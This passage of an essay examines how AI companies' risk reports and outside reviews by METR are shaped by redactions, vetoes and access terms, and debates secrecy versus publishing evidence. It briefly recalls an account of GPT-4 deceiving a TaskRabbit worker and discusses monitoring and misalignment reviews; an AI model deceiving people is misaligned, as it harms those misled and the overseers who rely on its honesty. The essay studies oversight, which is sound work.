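Outsiders cannot measure how often this happens without a register of planned tests, but there are some clues. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration of the company's research below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR's October review found a similar gap, because the public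 version left out examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look worse. Both omissions made the public version more reassuring. Two cases from one company do not establish a general pattern, and they came to light only because Anthropic let METR read the private version.

Anthropic has also published results that it could have kept quiet. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that the company's classifiers had a gap that no one there noticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how much the company had chosen to reveal, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers cannot test that presumption from the report itself.

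There is also some evidence of distortion towards alarm. Popular accounts of GPT-4 deceiving a TaskRabbit worker often leave out the researcher's part in it. This selective retelling does not show that researchers have left null results about deception unpublished.

### Who controls what reviewers publish

Outside reviewers can correct a selective account only if they see the missing evidence and can write about it. METR worked under several sets of terms in 2026.

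| Work by METR | What METR could examine | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February–March | The most capable internal models, their raw reasoning and private information | Redact its own private information or leave the pilot without notice |
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September | Information from Anthropic and ten business days of model access | Review and edit the draft, with METR approving the final text |
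| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part |
| Research acceleration assessment, November | The private risk report, internal data and staff interviews | Redact private information, with METR free to disclose that it had done so |

These rights affect what readers can infer even when companies don't use them. Anthropic could have stopped the October review but made no redactions. In response to Anthropic's comments, Jurkovic and colleagues changed only minor wording and improved a method. Readers know this because METR published the terms. If a company could secretly veto a review, readers would see only the reviews it had allowed.

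The pilot ended the companies' right to approve METR's public report but left them other ways to influence it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI could have withdrawn silently at any point before it approved the release of its private information. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the companies removed some supporting details without readers being told. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships, and any reviewer that needs companies to invite it back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it takes no money from them.

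Giving outside reviewers access can uncover problems before they write anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company was compiling records for METR when it found the transcripts its first search had missed, which led it to the fourth incident.

Anthropic loosened its terms in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that six METR staff can use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. But the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*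 (2026).

In the November assessment, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore know that the case rests partly on hidden evidence, but they cannot check whether they would have interpreted it as METR did. Brinsa quotes METR's view that this leaves readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

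### The argument over secrecy

Cotra thinks auditing is the wrong starting point for outside review. An auditor needs a precise claim to check, and she finds companies' claims about losing control of AI too vague to verify or disprove. She wants reviewers to investigate open questions as scientists would and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that METR, where she works, was not lying, but they could judge its interpretation of the evidence for themselves.

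She expects three benefits. Companies could learn one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which is hard for competitors to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who share the risk but gain much less from faster development, could help set standards. The public could tell a rigorous evaluator from one that was too friendly to the company. The November redactions weaken this last benefit most, because a lenient reviewer and a strict one could publish the same conclusion with the same passages blacked out.

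Anthropic says it withholds some information because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The concern about malicious actors clearly applies to a working cyberattack or instructions for a pathogen, but hardly to the number of trials, the number of failures or the comparison group. Attackers might learn from a high failure rate which model to try, but they could also learn that by testing the model themselves.

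Commercial secrecy is easier to justify when the evidence concerns AI research itself. Data on which parts of that research AI has sped up would show rivals what to automate next, and faster rivals would add to the danger that METR was investigating. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, made this argument and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead, so readers cannot tell how much of the secrecy is for safety. A reviewer could separate the passages it agrees are dangerous to publish from those that are only commercially sensitive.

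A requirement to publish could also discourage developers from looking for risks, as METR acknowledges in a preliminary proposal on disclosure summarised by PulseAugur. This is a serious objection to a rule that covers only the tests a company chooses to run, but a weaker one where the tests are mandatory, as under the EU code.

METR proposes a compromise in which companies share sensitive evidence in tiers, with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. This would protect most secrets and still expose a company's reasoning to criticism, but the public would have to trust a larger group of insiders instead of the company alone. Publishing the evidence later, when details of the model's training are worth less to rivals, would restore some public scrutiny, but only after the company had released the model.
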